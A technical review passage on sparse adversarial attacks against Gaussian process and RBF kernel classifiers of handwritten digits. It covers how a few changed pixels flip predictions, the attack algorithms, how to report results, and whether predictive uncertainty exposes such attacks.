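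That effect extends to images outside the training set. An image that differs from both members of the pair in four other pixels still gets a score of +0.61 or −0.61, depending only on the pixel that separates the pair. That pixel may mark a real difference between two digits in the pair, but in the third image it may be an accidental pen mark. Switching it still changes the class unless other training images nearby outweigh the pair. Such pairs can produce the large opposed sums S₁ and S₀ that made a score easy to overturn in the one-pixel calculation.

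With the Laplace approximation, the pair gets scores of only ±0.06, about a seventh of the 0.40 that an isolated training image would get. But the limit on the weights doesn't guarantee small scores, because each weight is multiplied by a similarity that can be as large as v. If v is 100, the pair gets scores of ±1.7, about half the 3.4 of an isolated image, and the same pixel again has a large effect. Contributions from many training images can also add up. With v = 1 and the logistic link, a sum of 5 requires at least six images, a small number for a training set of several hundred.

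### Why generalising leaves room for attack

A Gaussian process can learn something beyond its training images only if those images share influence. Nickisch and Rasmussen show that as the lengthscale goes to zero, the similarity matrix becomes v times the identity matrix, so the similarity between any two different images is zero. The model then gives every possible labelling of the n training images the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and one image's label carries no information about another's. They write that correlations in the prior are usually what makes learning possible.

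In the 2021 version of *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse and colleagues turn this into an argument about security. They begin with a classifier that an attacker cannot fool. They place a ball around each training image, small enough that every image inside it really belongs to the same class. The classifier gives an image the label of the ball it is in and rejects images outside all the balls. To get a different label, an attacker would have to move the image into a ball of the other class, where it would really be an example of that class.

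To behave like this, a Gaussian process needs a threshold below which it rejects an image, and no image may have a positive similarity to two training images at once. The RBF kernel can't meet the second condition because its similarities are never exactly zero, so the argument uses a kernel whose similarities can be. The matrix of similarities between training images is then the identity matrix, so each training image's weight is its own label. A new image's score is the label of the one training image near it times their similarity, and thresholding this score reproduces the balls.

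Such a classifier memorises its training images. It can label a new image inside one of the balls, but it cannot combine evidence from several training images. If the balls covered changes of up to ten fully switched pixels, the classifier would probably reject a digit drawn slightly to the left of every stored example, because moving a stroke changes many pixels.

The theorem also covers the case where the matrix is not the identity. Training images then influence the classification jointly, and the Gaussian process may accept images outside all the balls. For example, two training images of the same class have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and the classifier rejects any image whose score is below 0.5 in absolute value. A new image with a similarity of 0.4 to both is outside both balls, since neither training image alone would be enough to accept it. But regression without noise gives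 it a score of 2 × 0.4/1.5 = 0.53, so the classifier accepts it.

The published proof treats every training label as +1, so it doesn't strictly cover a training set with two classes, but the same thing can happen there. If the two training images belong to opposite classes and the new image has similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 to them, its score is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. The new image's distance from the opposite-class image raises the classifier's confidence enough that it accepts the image, even though the image is too far from its own class.

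The theorem needs the word "may" because the classifier can be secure in some cases. The proof first checks the highest-scoring image outside the balls. If its score is above the threshold, the classifier accepts an image outside the balls. If not, the classifier is "still secure" on that side, and the proof repeats the check for the lowest score. Noise can make the classifier secure in this sense. Suppose the two same-class images have a similarity of 0.9 and σ² is 0.2. An image outside both balls has a similarity below 0.5 to each, so its score is below (0.5 + 0.5)/2.1 = 0.48, and the classifier rejects it. The two training images still share influence, but the classifier now also rejects some images inside the balls.

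An identity matrix does not guarantee safety either. Two training images can have zero similarity while an image halfway between them has a similarity of 0.3 to both. If the two training images have the same label, the halfway image scores 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. The second condition rules this out by keeping the training images' regions of influence from overlapping, which is a stronger requirement than an identity matrix.

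The conflict with learning also depends on how a Gaussian process adds up similarities. A classifier that gives an image the label of any ball it falls into, and rejects images outside all the balls, would be just as secure with thousands of overlapping balls of the same class. It could cover more of the space as the training set grew.

Bradshaw and colleagues report a similar trade-off from work on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that shallow radial basis function networks resist adversarial examples but generalise badly, and had found it difficult to train deeper ones that did better. The attack involved changes every pixel slightly, so this is not evidence about the effect of changing only a few pixels.

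Grosse and colleagues conclude that a "GP, as it learns, is vulnerable to evasion attacks", which is more than the theorem proves. A useful classifier should accept images outside the balls, and it may correctly label most of the natural digits it accepts there. An attack needs a region that the classifier accepts with the wrong label, close to an image that it classifies correctly. The theorem doesn't show that such a region exists, or how many pixels would have to change to reach one.

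## How changes to several pixels combine into a recognisable shape

With a linear classifier, the effects of several changed pixels add up. With an RBF kernel, each changed pixel multiplies the input's similarity to each training image by a factor, and the classifier then adds up the weighted similarities. The joint effect of two changes can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

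### Two pixels together

Suppose the lengthscale is 1 and an attacker turns two black pixels white. Each change multiplies the similarity to a training image by 1.65 if that image has ink at that pixel, and divides it by 1.65 if it doesn't. Three training images contribute to the score. One belongs to the target class and has ink at both pixels. The other two belong to the source class, and each has ink at only one of the two pixels.

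| Pixels switched | Target image (ink at both) | Source image (ink at the first) | Source image (ink at the second) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| First only | 1.65 | −1.65 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Second only | 1.65 | −0.61 | −1.65 | −0.61 |
| Both | 2.72 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.72 |

Switching the first pixel brings the input closer to the target image, but also closer to one of the source images, and these two effects cancel. The score rises by 0.39 only because the input moves away from the other source image. Switching both pixels raises the score by 1.72 and changes the class. The increases from switching each pixel alone add up to 0.79, which would leave the image in its original class.

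For small changes, the interaction of two pixels j and m is the rate at which changing one of them alters the slope of the score along the other. Differentiating the kernel with respect to pixel j brings down a factor of (x_ij − x_j)/l² from the exponent. This factor does not contain pixel m, so differentiating again with respect to m just brings down a second one:

∂²f/∂x_j∂x_m = (1/l⁴) Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x_ij − x_j)(x_im − x_m)

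*Kernel Methods and their derivatives* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) lists the same mixed derivative for the RBF kernel, with 4γ² in place of 1/l⁴.

If both pixels start out black, the product in the formula is zero unless the training image has ink at both. Target-class images usually have positive weights, so two pixels that both have ink in those images reinforce each other, whereas two that both have ink in source-class images work against each other. For example, two neighbouring points reinforce each other if they lie on a stroke that the target digit has and the source digit lacks.

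The formula can mislead for full switches, just as the gradient can. Suppose a target image with ink at both pixels contributes 1 to the score, a source image with ink at neither contributes −4, and the lengthscale is still 1. The formula gives a positive interaction, but each switch alone raises the score by 2.22 and the two together raise it by 4.25, less than twice as much. The second switch adds less because the first has already weakened the source image's contribution.

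The exact interaction of two full switches is

Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(r_ij − 1)(r_im − 1)

where r_ij is the factor by which switching pixel j changes the similarity to training image i. For two black pixels, the product of the brackets is positive if the training image has ink at both or at neither, and negative if it has ink at only one. The pixels reinforce each other when they tend to match in target-class images and differ in source-class images.

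The size of this effect depends on the lengthscale. If an attacker switches five black pixels and a training image has ink at all of them, its similarity grows by a factor of 12.2 at a lengthscale of 1. Adding the five separate effects would give a factor of only 4.2. At a lengthscale of 4, the similarity grows by 16.9%, and adding the separate effects would give 15.9%. Smith and colleagues used a lengthscale of 4 for their attacks on zeros and ones, some of which needed only five pixels. For attacks that small, adding the separate effects is a good approximation for each training image, though the errors can still matter if the score is a small difference between large sums.

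### The gradient as a picture

The gradient has one number for each pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. Multiplying out the brackets in its formula gives

∇f(x) = (1/l²)[Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) xᵢ − f(x) x]

The first term is a sum of training images, each weighted by its αᵢ and its similarity to the input. The second term is a copy of the input, scaled by the score. (For an SVM, the scale is f(x) − b, because the constant b does not come from any training image.)

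At the decision boundary of a Gaussian process, f(x) is zero and the copy of the input disappears. The positive and negative contributions to the score are then equal in size. If all the target-class weights are positive and all the source-class weights negative, the gradient is proportional to

(weighted average of the target images) − (weighted average of the source images)

The first average gives the most weight to target images that resemble the input, and the second does the same for source images. A pixel comes out bright if the target images have ink there and the source images don't, and dark if the reverse is true. Strokes that both classes share cancel out. For a 3 near the boundary with the 8s, the picture should show the strokes on the left that would close the two loops.

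Away from the boundary, the picture changes. Suppose the input belongs to the source class, the target images contribute 1 to the score and the source images −4, so that f(x) is −3. Rearranging the terms then gives

l² ∇f(x) = (target average − source average) + 3(x − source average)

The second part contains whatever distinguishes the input from similar images of its own class, such as an unusual slant. Following it exaggerates those peculiarities, which moves the image away from its own class without making it look like the other one. If the input is typical of its class, the second part is small and the target shape may still be visible.

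Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* gives a reason to expect the gradient to be meaningful. A kernel implicitly places every image in a space with many more dimensions, where the classifier is linear. Golland looked for the small change to an image that moves it towards the other class in that space with as little sideways movement as possible, since sideways movement doesn't affect the score. With most kernels, this change differs from the gradient. With an RBF kernel, however, all small changes of the same L2 size move the image equally far in the larger space, so the gradient, which moves it furthest towards the other class, also moves it least sideways, although some sideways movement always remains.

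Golland applied this to the outlines of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in people with and without schizophrenia. The gradient of an RBF classifier gave a deformation concentrated in the bulbous head of the hippocampus. The deformation was nearly the same for the first five support vectors in each group, but its direction was reversed between patients and controls. Golland recommends drawing the gradient for examples close to the boundary. In a demonstration with two inputs, the gradients far from the boundary were about a tenth as large as those near it.

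*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* has pictures of this kind for an SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on 47 twos and 53 eights of 16 × 16 pixels. The SVM made no errors on the training set and had a 5% error rate on the test set. For one of the twos, the picture showed the missing parts of an eight, and adding them turned the digit into an eight. Other twos also needed some ink removed. One of the "twos" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and the picture still showed what to add and remove.

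The shapes were less clear on the test set. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. The study also took equal steps along the original gradient without recalculating it, so the direction could become less accurate as the digit changed.

These pictures show the gradient of a simpler classifier that the study used to imitate the SVM, because an SVM does not output probabilities. This stand-in compares the input's total similarity to each class, and it disagreed with the SVM on only 2% of the test images. But for any input, the stand-in's gradient reduces to a weighted average of the other class's images minus a weighted average of the images in the input's own class. The SVM's gradient takes that form only under special conditions, so pictures of it might have been less clear.

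### When no shape appears

An attack that changes few pixels keeps only the strongest points of the picture. For a zero close to the boundary with the ones, the picture should show a bright vertical bar through the middle and a dark ring around it, and the attack would keep perhaps five dots from these shapes. Anyone who had seen the whole picture could tell why the dots were there, but the dots alone would hardly suggest a 1. The attacks by Grosse and colleagues changed fewer than three pixels on average, too few to draw a stroke.

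A short lengthscale can spoil the picture even before the attacker selects any pixels. For example, two target images with equal weights might be at squared distances of 40 and 50 from the input. At a lengthscale of 8 they count almost equally, and the average covers many training images. At a lengthscale of 2 the nearer one counts 3.5 times as much, and at a lengthscale of 1 it counts 148 times as much. The gradient then contains fragments of a single training image, including any accidental marks on it.

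The weights can also prevent a shape from appearing. Regression on the labels can give some target images negative weights, which subtract their strokes from those of the other target images. An SVM's weights have the right signs, but its support vectors are often the hard cases of each class, which tend to look like those of the other class. The two classes' averages may then nearly cancel, leaving only scattered differences.

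Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split a classifier's score into parts and drew the gradient of each one. They worked with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide neural network behaves during training. The table K of similarities between training images can be broken down into patterns called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. If vⱼ is an eigenvector and λⱼ is its eigenvalue, the weights for regression without noise are

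α = Σ (1/λⱼ)(vⱼ·y) vⱼ

Tsilivis and Kempe call the contribution of each term in this sum to the score a feature. They tested how well each feature classified new images and how much of that accuracy remained after an attack on the feature itself.

In photographs of cars and aeroplanes, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to withstand attack, and people could make sense of pictures of these features. The fourth feature seemed to show the image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The pictures were similar for seven different kernels. Many of the other features also helped to classify new images but failed under attack, and their pictures looked random to people. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

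The same decomposition works for an RBF kernel, although Tsilivis and Kempe did not test one and their attacks changed every pixel slightly. It explains the opposite-class pair from the previous section, whose two images differ in a single pixel. At a lengthscale of 2, the similarity table for these images has an eigenvalue of 1.88 for the same-label pattern and 0.12 for the opposite-label pattern. Dividing the labels by 0.12 gives the large weights of ±8.5. The gradient of the opposite-label feature is close to a single dot at the pixel where the images differ. Noise weakens this feature much more than the same-label one, just as it reduced the reliance on differences between correlated pixels, so it should suppress such dots more than broad strokes.

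### Turning a 3 into a 7

An attacker can also deliberately make the altered image look like the target class. Biggio and colleagues compared attacks with and without this aim on a handwritten 3 that they wanted the classifier to label as a 7. They trained a linear SVM on 100 digits and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. Each step of the attack changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels out of 255, up to 5,000 over the whole attack. That limit equals switching about 20 pixels between black and white, though the attack could spread the change over any number of pixels.

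With the 3s as the positive class, the attack looked for an image x that minimised

f(x) − λ p(x)

Here p(x) estimates how common images like x are in the target class, based on their similarity to examples of that class. With λ = 0, the attack only lowers the score. With a larger λ, it also moves the image towards the 7s, an effect Biggio and colleagues call mimicry.

With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the SVM reliably labelled the altered image as a 7, but the image only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and after 500 steps the image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. *AdversariaLib* (2016), an open-source library for testing classifiers, includes a script that runs an adapted version of the attack.

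The gradient of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of training images and is the same for every input. The attack without mimicry therefore added a mixture of 7s and subtracted a mixture of 3s, but still produced only a faint 7. So a gradient made of training images does not guarantee a recognisable digit. The experiment used one digit and one small training set. The descriptions of the images come from Biggio and colleagues, who did not measure how other people would read them.

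Following the gradient of an RBF classifier already moves the input towards similar target images, much as mimicry does, but this effect is weak if the input is far from all of them. In the experiments on malicious PDF files, mimicry made attacks on a linear SVM less successful because it took a less direct route. But it clearly helped against an RBF SVM with γ = 1 (a lengthscale of about 0.7) by steering the attack away from flat regions. An attacker may therefore have a practical reason to produce images that resemble the target class when the classifier has a short lengthscale.

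### An attack or a different digit?

If an attacker adds real strokes of an 8 to a 3, the classifier may be right to call it an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish such cases from mistakes by imagining a labeller who gives every image its true class or marks it as unreadable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input made by an attacker on which the classifier and this labeller disagree. Since the true label of an altered image is hard to establish, researchers usually count any small change that flips the prediction and assume the true label has stayed the same.

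That assumption can fail when only a few pixels change. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Their method takes an MNIST digit, finds the training image of another class that most resembles it after small shifts and rotations, and groups the pixels that differ between the two into clusters. It then adds some of the clusters to the original, so that the changes form pieces of strokes. They made 100 such images, and for 55 of them at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. Those 55 had a median of 25 changed pixels. People almost never disagreed about unaltered digits, so the changes must have caused the new labels.

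This supports calling the result a changed digit if the attack adds 20 or more pixels along the strokes of the target class. A classifier that kept the old label would then be wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that changes three or five scattered pixels. Few people would read a zero with five white dots in the middle as a 1, so a classifier that confidently does so is wrong. The mixture of a 3 and a 7 falls between these cases. If people can't agree on what it is, neither label is correct, but the classifier is still wrong to be confident.

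Counting the changed pixels is not enough to decide such cases, because 25 scattered specks may leave a digit readable while 25 pixels in a line may change it into another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same true class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images. For a particular attack, the practical test is to show people the altered images and ask what they see.

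In some applications, the correct class doesn't depend on how the input looks. A malicious PDF file with many features of a harmless one is still malicious if its exploit works, so a classifier that labels it harmless has made an error. The correct reading of a digit on a cheque depends mostly on its appearance. If a clerk would also read the altered digit as an 8, the attacker has forged the cheque and the classifier has read it correctly.

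The distinction also affects how much robustness a designer should want. On the images that people had relabelled, an ordinary neural network gave the new label 80% of the time. A network designed to resist attacks on a few pixels did so only 38% of the time, because it tended to keep the original label. Tramèr and colleagues did not test kernel classifiers, but any classifier that never changes its label when 25 pixels change will get some of these digits wrong.

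## Finding a small set of pixels that changes the class

If an attack changes an image's class by altering five pixels, then five are enough for that image, but fewer might also work. Finding the minimum is much harder. An image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five, and *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore use approximate methods, and better methods often find smaller sets.

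### Following the strongest gradient

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse and colleagues introduced a simple attack on Gaussian processes called GPJM. It changes one pixel at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
2. Among the pixels not yet changed, choose the one with the largest gradient in absolute value.
3. Set it to black or white, whichever the gradient's sign suggests will move the score towards the other class.
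4. Stop if the class has changed or the number of changed pixels has passed a preset budget. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The published pseudocode sets the chosen pixel to +1 or −1, matching the gradient's sign. For images with values between 0 and 1, an implementation needs to use 1 (white) or 0 (black) instead. It also has to reverse the sign when the attacker wants to lower the score.

Step 2 can waste changes, because the pixel with the largest gradient may already be at the extreme value the step would set it to. The neural-network attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* avoids this by multiplying the gradient by the distance the pixel can still move. For example, brightening a pixel with a grey level of 0.9 and a gradient of 1 has a predicted effect of 0.1, less than the 0.3 for a black pixel with a gradient of 0.3.

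GPJM adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 for neural networks. JSMA ranks the input features by the gradient of the network's output and raises the top-ranked ones to their maximum value. GPJM does much the same with the gradient of the Gaussian process's score.

Grosse and colleagues also tried both attacks on data other than digits. Against a Gaussian process, GPJM changed an average of 2.02 features in PDF files described by 1,223 yes-or-no features, and 6.85 in emails described by 57 features. Against a neural network, JSMA changed an average of 0.68 features in the PDF files and 3.79 in the emails. Among the digits, fooling the network also took fewer changes than fooling the Gaussian process for threes and eights (1.13 versus 2.76), but more for ones and nines (1.85 versus 1.47).

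These averages cover only the altered inputs that ended up in the wrong class. An average of 0.68 is possible only if some files needed no change, probably because the network already misclassified them.

### When the extreme value overshoots

JSMA's original target was a network with sigmoid units, whose response to an input is nearly linear at first and then levels off. In the 2019 version of their paper, Smith and colleagues point out that setting an input to its extreme value is likely to be effective against such a network. Moving the input further in a direction that helps the attack usually keeps helping, or at worst stops making a difference. With a Gaussian process that uses an RBF kernel, however, the score can rise and then fall as the input keeps moving in the same direction.

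One reason the attack cannot reach a confident score for the target class is that white dots where no training image has ink pull the score towards zero, its prior mean. At a lengthscale of 4, one such dot reduces the score by 3% and ten reduce it by 27%. At a lengthscale of 1, ten reduce it by more than 99%.

*Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, a notebook for the open-source attack library ART, shows the same drift on a toy problem with two inputs and 100 training points. Some attacked points move away from all the data instead of towards the other class, and many of the attacks fail. The attacks could change both inputs, so the notebook gives no pixel count.

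Smith and colleagues use a line search to avoid overshooting. The attack uses the gradient to pick a pixel, then gives that pixel the grey level that changes the score most. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the score peaked at a grey level of 0.44, the search would stop at 0.44, while GPJM would continue to white and leave the score lower than it was at the start. The search takes little computation because a stored image has only 256 grey levels.

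Smith and colleagues ran this attack on all 470 test images of zeros and ones that the classifier labelled confidently. They aimed to make the classifier confidently wrong by moving each image's score from one percentile threshold to the other. The smallest successful attacks changed five pixels. The classifier had a lengthscale of 4 and a kernel variance v of 202, the values that made the training labels most probable. This variance gives the scores a prior standard deviation of about 14, so the classifier can make extremely confident predictions. They also proved that at least three pixels have to change in this model, so the true minimum is three, four or five.

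They do not state the resolution of these images. In other experiments they used zeros and ones at 15 × 15 pixels, where the classifier used 124 of the pixels, and at 28 × 28, where it used 475. Five pixels would be 4% of the inputs at the lower resolution and 1% at the higher. They also do not report the median number of pixels changed or the share of the 470 images that changed class, so the result describes only the most vulnerable images. A typical zero or one could need many more changes.

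Smith and colleagues also briefly tried an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which starts from a successful change to many pixels and restores those that seem to matter least, based on the gradient at the altered image. Against the Gaussian process, it ended with more changed pixels than the line search did. Smith and colleagues suspect that this gradient is a poor guide for a Gaussian process, especially when the target score is far from the decision boundary.

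The one-pixel formula supports this explanation. Restoring a pixel often changes its value by a large amount, and the gradient's error for large changes grows with the size of the score. Near a peak of the score, the gradients for all pixels are also close to zero, so they barely distinguish one pixel from another.

For neural networks, the gradient can predict the effect of removing a pixel from the changed set better than the effect of adding one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested both on five networks that classify photographs. The rank correlation between the predicted and true effects was 0.43 to 0.65 for removing a pixel, but only about 0.1 for adding one. An attacker who knows the weights of an RBF classifier can easily compute the exact effect of either change instead of relying on the gradient's prediction.

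### Trying every pixel and every pair

An exhaustive search starts by computing the factor by which switching each pixel changes the similarity to each training image. The score after several switches is the sum of the training images' original contributions, each multiplied by its factors for the switched pixels. When each set is built by adding one pixel to a smaller set, computing its score takes only one new multiplication per training image.

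The times in the table are for attacking one image, with 1,000 training images and a computer that does a billion multiplications a second.

| Pixels switched | Sets in a 64-pixel image | Sets in a 784-pixel image | Time for 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 784 | under 1 millisecond |
| 2 | 2,016 | 306,936 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 41,664 | 80 million | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 635,376 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
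| 5 | 7.6 million | 2.4 trillion | 28 days |

Trying all single pixels and pairs is practical even at full resolution. For a 64-pixel image, trying every set of five takes about eight seconds.

If no pair changes the class, two full switches are not enough for that image. Changes to intermediate grey levels could still be enough, because they sometimes move the score further. Trying all 256 levels for both pixels in every pair would multiply the work by 65,536, increasing the time from 0.3 seconds to about five and a half hours.

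Random sampling takes less time but gives a weaker result, because it can miss the pixel changes with the largest effect. Smith and colleagues tried a million random one-pixel changes on digits reduced to 3 × 3 pixels, using a classifier that separated low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The largest effect on the score was 0.246, less than half of the 0.532 needed for a confident misclassification.

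A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. The lengthscale is 1, and pixels A, B and C all start out black. A target image with ink at A and B contributes 1 to the score. Two source images, one with ink only at A and the other only at B, contribute −1.1 each. None of the three images has ink at C. The score therefore starts at −1.2, and the attacker needs to make it positive.

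| Method | Pixels changed, in order | Score after each change |
|---|---|---|
| GPJM | none | stays at −1.2 |
| Best single switch at each step | C, A, B | −0.73, −0.50, 0.31 |
| Gradient with line search | A, B | −0.83, 0.52 |
| Every pair | A and B together | 0.52 |

The gradient is −0.1 at A and B and zero at C. GPJM therefore sets A or B to black, but both are already black, so it makes no progress. A method that picks the best single switch starts with C, because that moves the score towards zero fastest. But switching C cannot change the class by itself, and it leaves the final score lower. The line search tries white for A even though the gradient there is negative, which improves the score. After that change, the gradient at B is positive.

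The methods differ clearly in these numbers, but the line search won't always do so well. It still uses the gradient to choose a pixel, so it can miss one whose gradient is near zero even though switching it fully would have a large effect.

### Searching without the weights

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can send altered images to the classifier and compare the scores it returns. Switching each pixel of a 784-pixel image one at a time takes 784 queries. To find larger sets of pixels, the attacker needs a more selective search.

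The one-pixel attack, which Su and colleagues published in 2019, uses an evolutionary algorithm that combines candidate changes into new ones and keeps those that work better. Smith and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that one pixel can fool a typical neural network. Another attack, Sparse-RS, starts by setting randomly chosen pixels to random extreme values. It repeatedly replaces some of them and keeps the new set only if the attack's loss falls, for example when the correct class's score moves closer to another class's score.

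A random search succeeds much sooner if it keeps only the changes that improve the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker can change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. A random search that keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every step and has no information about which pixels help has at most about a one in 70 million chance of success at each step.

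The calculation assumes that the pixels' effects are additive. With an RBF kernel, two pixels may help only when they change together, so a search that changes one at a time can get stuck. Searching by score avoids misleading gradient signs, but it has trouble in the flat regions of a classifier with a short lengthscale because the scores hardly differ there either.

### The strongest current attacks

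Since 2024, researchers have published several stronger attacks for neural networks. σ-zero looks for a small set of pixels by gradient descent. A pixel count has no useful gradient, since it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + 0.001)

Here δⱼ is the change to pixel j. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each step, σ-zero sets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the network misclassifies the image, so that fewer pixels stay changed, and lowers it otherwise.

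Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on two MNIST networks trained to resist other kinds of attack. The median number of changed pixels was 16 for one network and 9 for the other. An older attack, SparseFool, needed 469 and 463 on the same networks. Testing only with SparseFool would make these networks seem far more robust than they are.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes a gradient-based attack and pairs it with one that needs no gradients, to make testing more reliable. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smoothed count, and can limit how many groups of pixels change, as well as how many single pixels.

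In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). This attack draws new pixels at random but favours those with large gradients, and uses the gradient's sign to set their values. It keeps the new set only if the loss falls, and avoids proposing the same pixel twice until it has accepted a change. When GRS could change 20 pixels per image, nine networks trained to resist other kinds of attack on small colour photographs still classified 3% to 12% of the images correctly, compared with 19% to 37% for σ-zero.

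No published work seems to have tested any of these attacks on a kernel classifier. Cinà and colleagues used 18 neural networks, and the GRS experiments used 17. The five-pixel result for zeros and ones comes from a fairly simple greedy attack, so a stronger one might succeed with three or four pixels.

The main idea of GRS would be easy to adapt to an RBF classifier with known weights. If an attack has changed five of 784 pixels, there are 3,895 ways to swap one of the five for an unchanged pixel. With 1,000 training images, computing the exact score for every swap takes about four million multiplications, which takes milliseconds. An evaluator could make the best swap, repeat until no swap helps, then check whether the attack still works with one fewer pixel.

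### Reporting the result

A pixel count is hard to interpret without knowing the score the attack had to reach, so the counts for GPJM and the line search are not comparable. A report should also give the image resolution, the number of pixels the classifier uses, and the kernel settings. For colour images, it should say what counts as one change, because Cinà and colleagues count a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, whereas GRS counts the whole pixel once.

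The smallest number of changed pixels shows how easily the most vulnerable test image can be fooled, and the median describes a typical image. Reports should give both, along with the share of images that changed class within the budget. They should not count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack as successes.

Averaging the number of changed pixels over only the successful attacks can be misleading. If 40 of 100 images change class after two pixels and the other 60 never do, the average is two, even though the attack failed on most images. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by treating each failure as an infinite count, which makes the median in this example infinite. They also plot the success rate against the number of pixels allowed.

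Han and Rubinstein stopped each of their attacks on SVMs after 30 steps because further changes would have been obvious to a person checking the images. They note that a higher limit would have raised the success rate. The limit suits an attacker who has to avoid notice, but one who only has to keep the number of changed pixels small may have no reason to stop there.

A failed attack does not prove that no small set of pixels can change the class. GRS's developers tested two networks trained with examples made by Sparse-PGD. The networks still classified 75% to 84% of the images correctly when attacked with Sparse-PGD, but only 35% to 61% when attacked with Sparse-RS, which does not use the gradient. Anyone who tested only with Sparse-PGD would have counted many images as safe even though Sparse-RS could change their class with the same number of pixels.

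## Checking whether the classifier's uncertainty reveals the attack

A Gaussian process gives a posterior variance with every score, and the attacks described so far do not account for it. If changing a few pixels raised the variance well above its usual level, the classifier could withhold the label or send the image to a person. The attack would then fail even if the score had the wrong sign.

The classifier's uncertainty should reveal the attack, because the variance rises with distance from the training images, and a digit with white specks in odd places is unlike any of them. The defender also doesn't need to know in advance which attack to expect.

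### An argument that adversarial examples cannot exist

Gal and Smith (2018) turned this idea into a theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They stated it for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that fit the training data, but it extends to other models that meet the same conditions. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is within a small margin of 0 or 1, such as below 10% or above 90%.

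The theorem assumes that no training image has both labels. The classifier must assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whichever is correct, to every training image and every variation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a slightly shifted digit. Because the probability changes continuously with the image, each of these images has a ball around it in which the classifier confidently predicts the same class. Finally, uncertainty must rise fast enough to rule out confident predictions outside the balls. Gal and Smith measure uncertainty by how much the plausible functions disagree about the label.

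A confident prediction can occur only inside a ball, where the label is correct. An attacker who gets a confident prediction of the other class must therefore have moved the image next to a real example of that class.

Gal and Smith note that they have not proved that such a classifier exists, and that some Gaussian processes will fail the last condition, depending on the kernel and its settings. An ordinary Gaussian process on pixels also has trouble with the other conditions. In the earlier example with the logistic link and v = 100, an isolated training image had a score of 3.4, which gives a probability of at most 97%. A bigger problem is that a shifted digit is far from the original under the RBF kernel. Gal and Smith say that a model without the right invariances can still be free of adversarial examples, but will give uncertain predictions for many valid images. The classifier made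 of balls around its training images had the same weakness.

They also tested neural networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but nearly exact way to average over networks. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 succeeded on 14% of images, while random noise of the same size succeeded on 10%. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 52%. But in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used the same training method on the standard MNIST digits, and an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.26% to 0.57%.

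### A Gaussian process on top of a neural network

In 2017, Bradshaw and colleagues reported encouraging results with a hybrid model, a neural network whose last layer they replaced with a Gaussian process using an RBF kernel. They trained the two parts together on all ten MNIST digits. Under a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. When they gave the hybrid images made to fool the ordinary network, its predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all ten classes as the changes got larger. A stronger attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change, failed against the hybrid on 381 of 1,000 test images. Where it succeeded, it needed larger changes on average than against the ordinary network.

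These attacks were not designed to keep the uncertainty low, and they could change every pixel. The hybrid's kernel compared features computed by the network rather than the pixels themselves, so the formula for the effect of one pixel does not apply to it.

Researchers still use this approach. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) used the variance of a similar hybrid to decide when to distrust a detector of AI-generated pictures. The variance check rejected up to 80% of successful attacks, but the study used two standard kinds of attack that are normally designed to change only the label.

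### What five changed pixels do to the variance

Fully switching m pixels moves the image a squared distance of m from the original. With v = 1, the altered image's similarity to the original is exp(−m/2l²). If the original is a training image and there is no noise, the variance is zero for the original and at most 1 − exp(−m/l²) for the altered image, since other training images can only reduce it.

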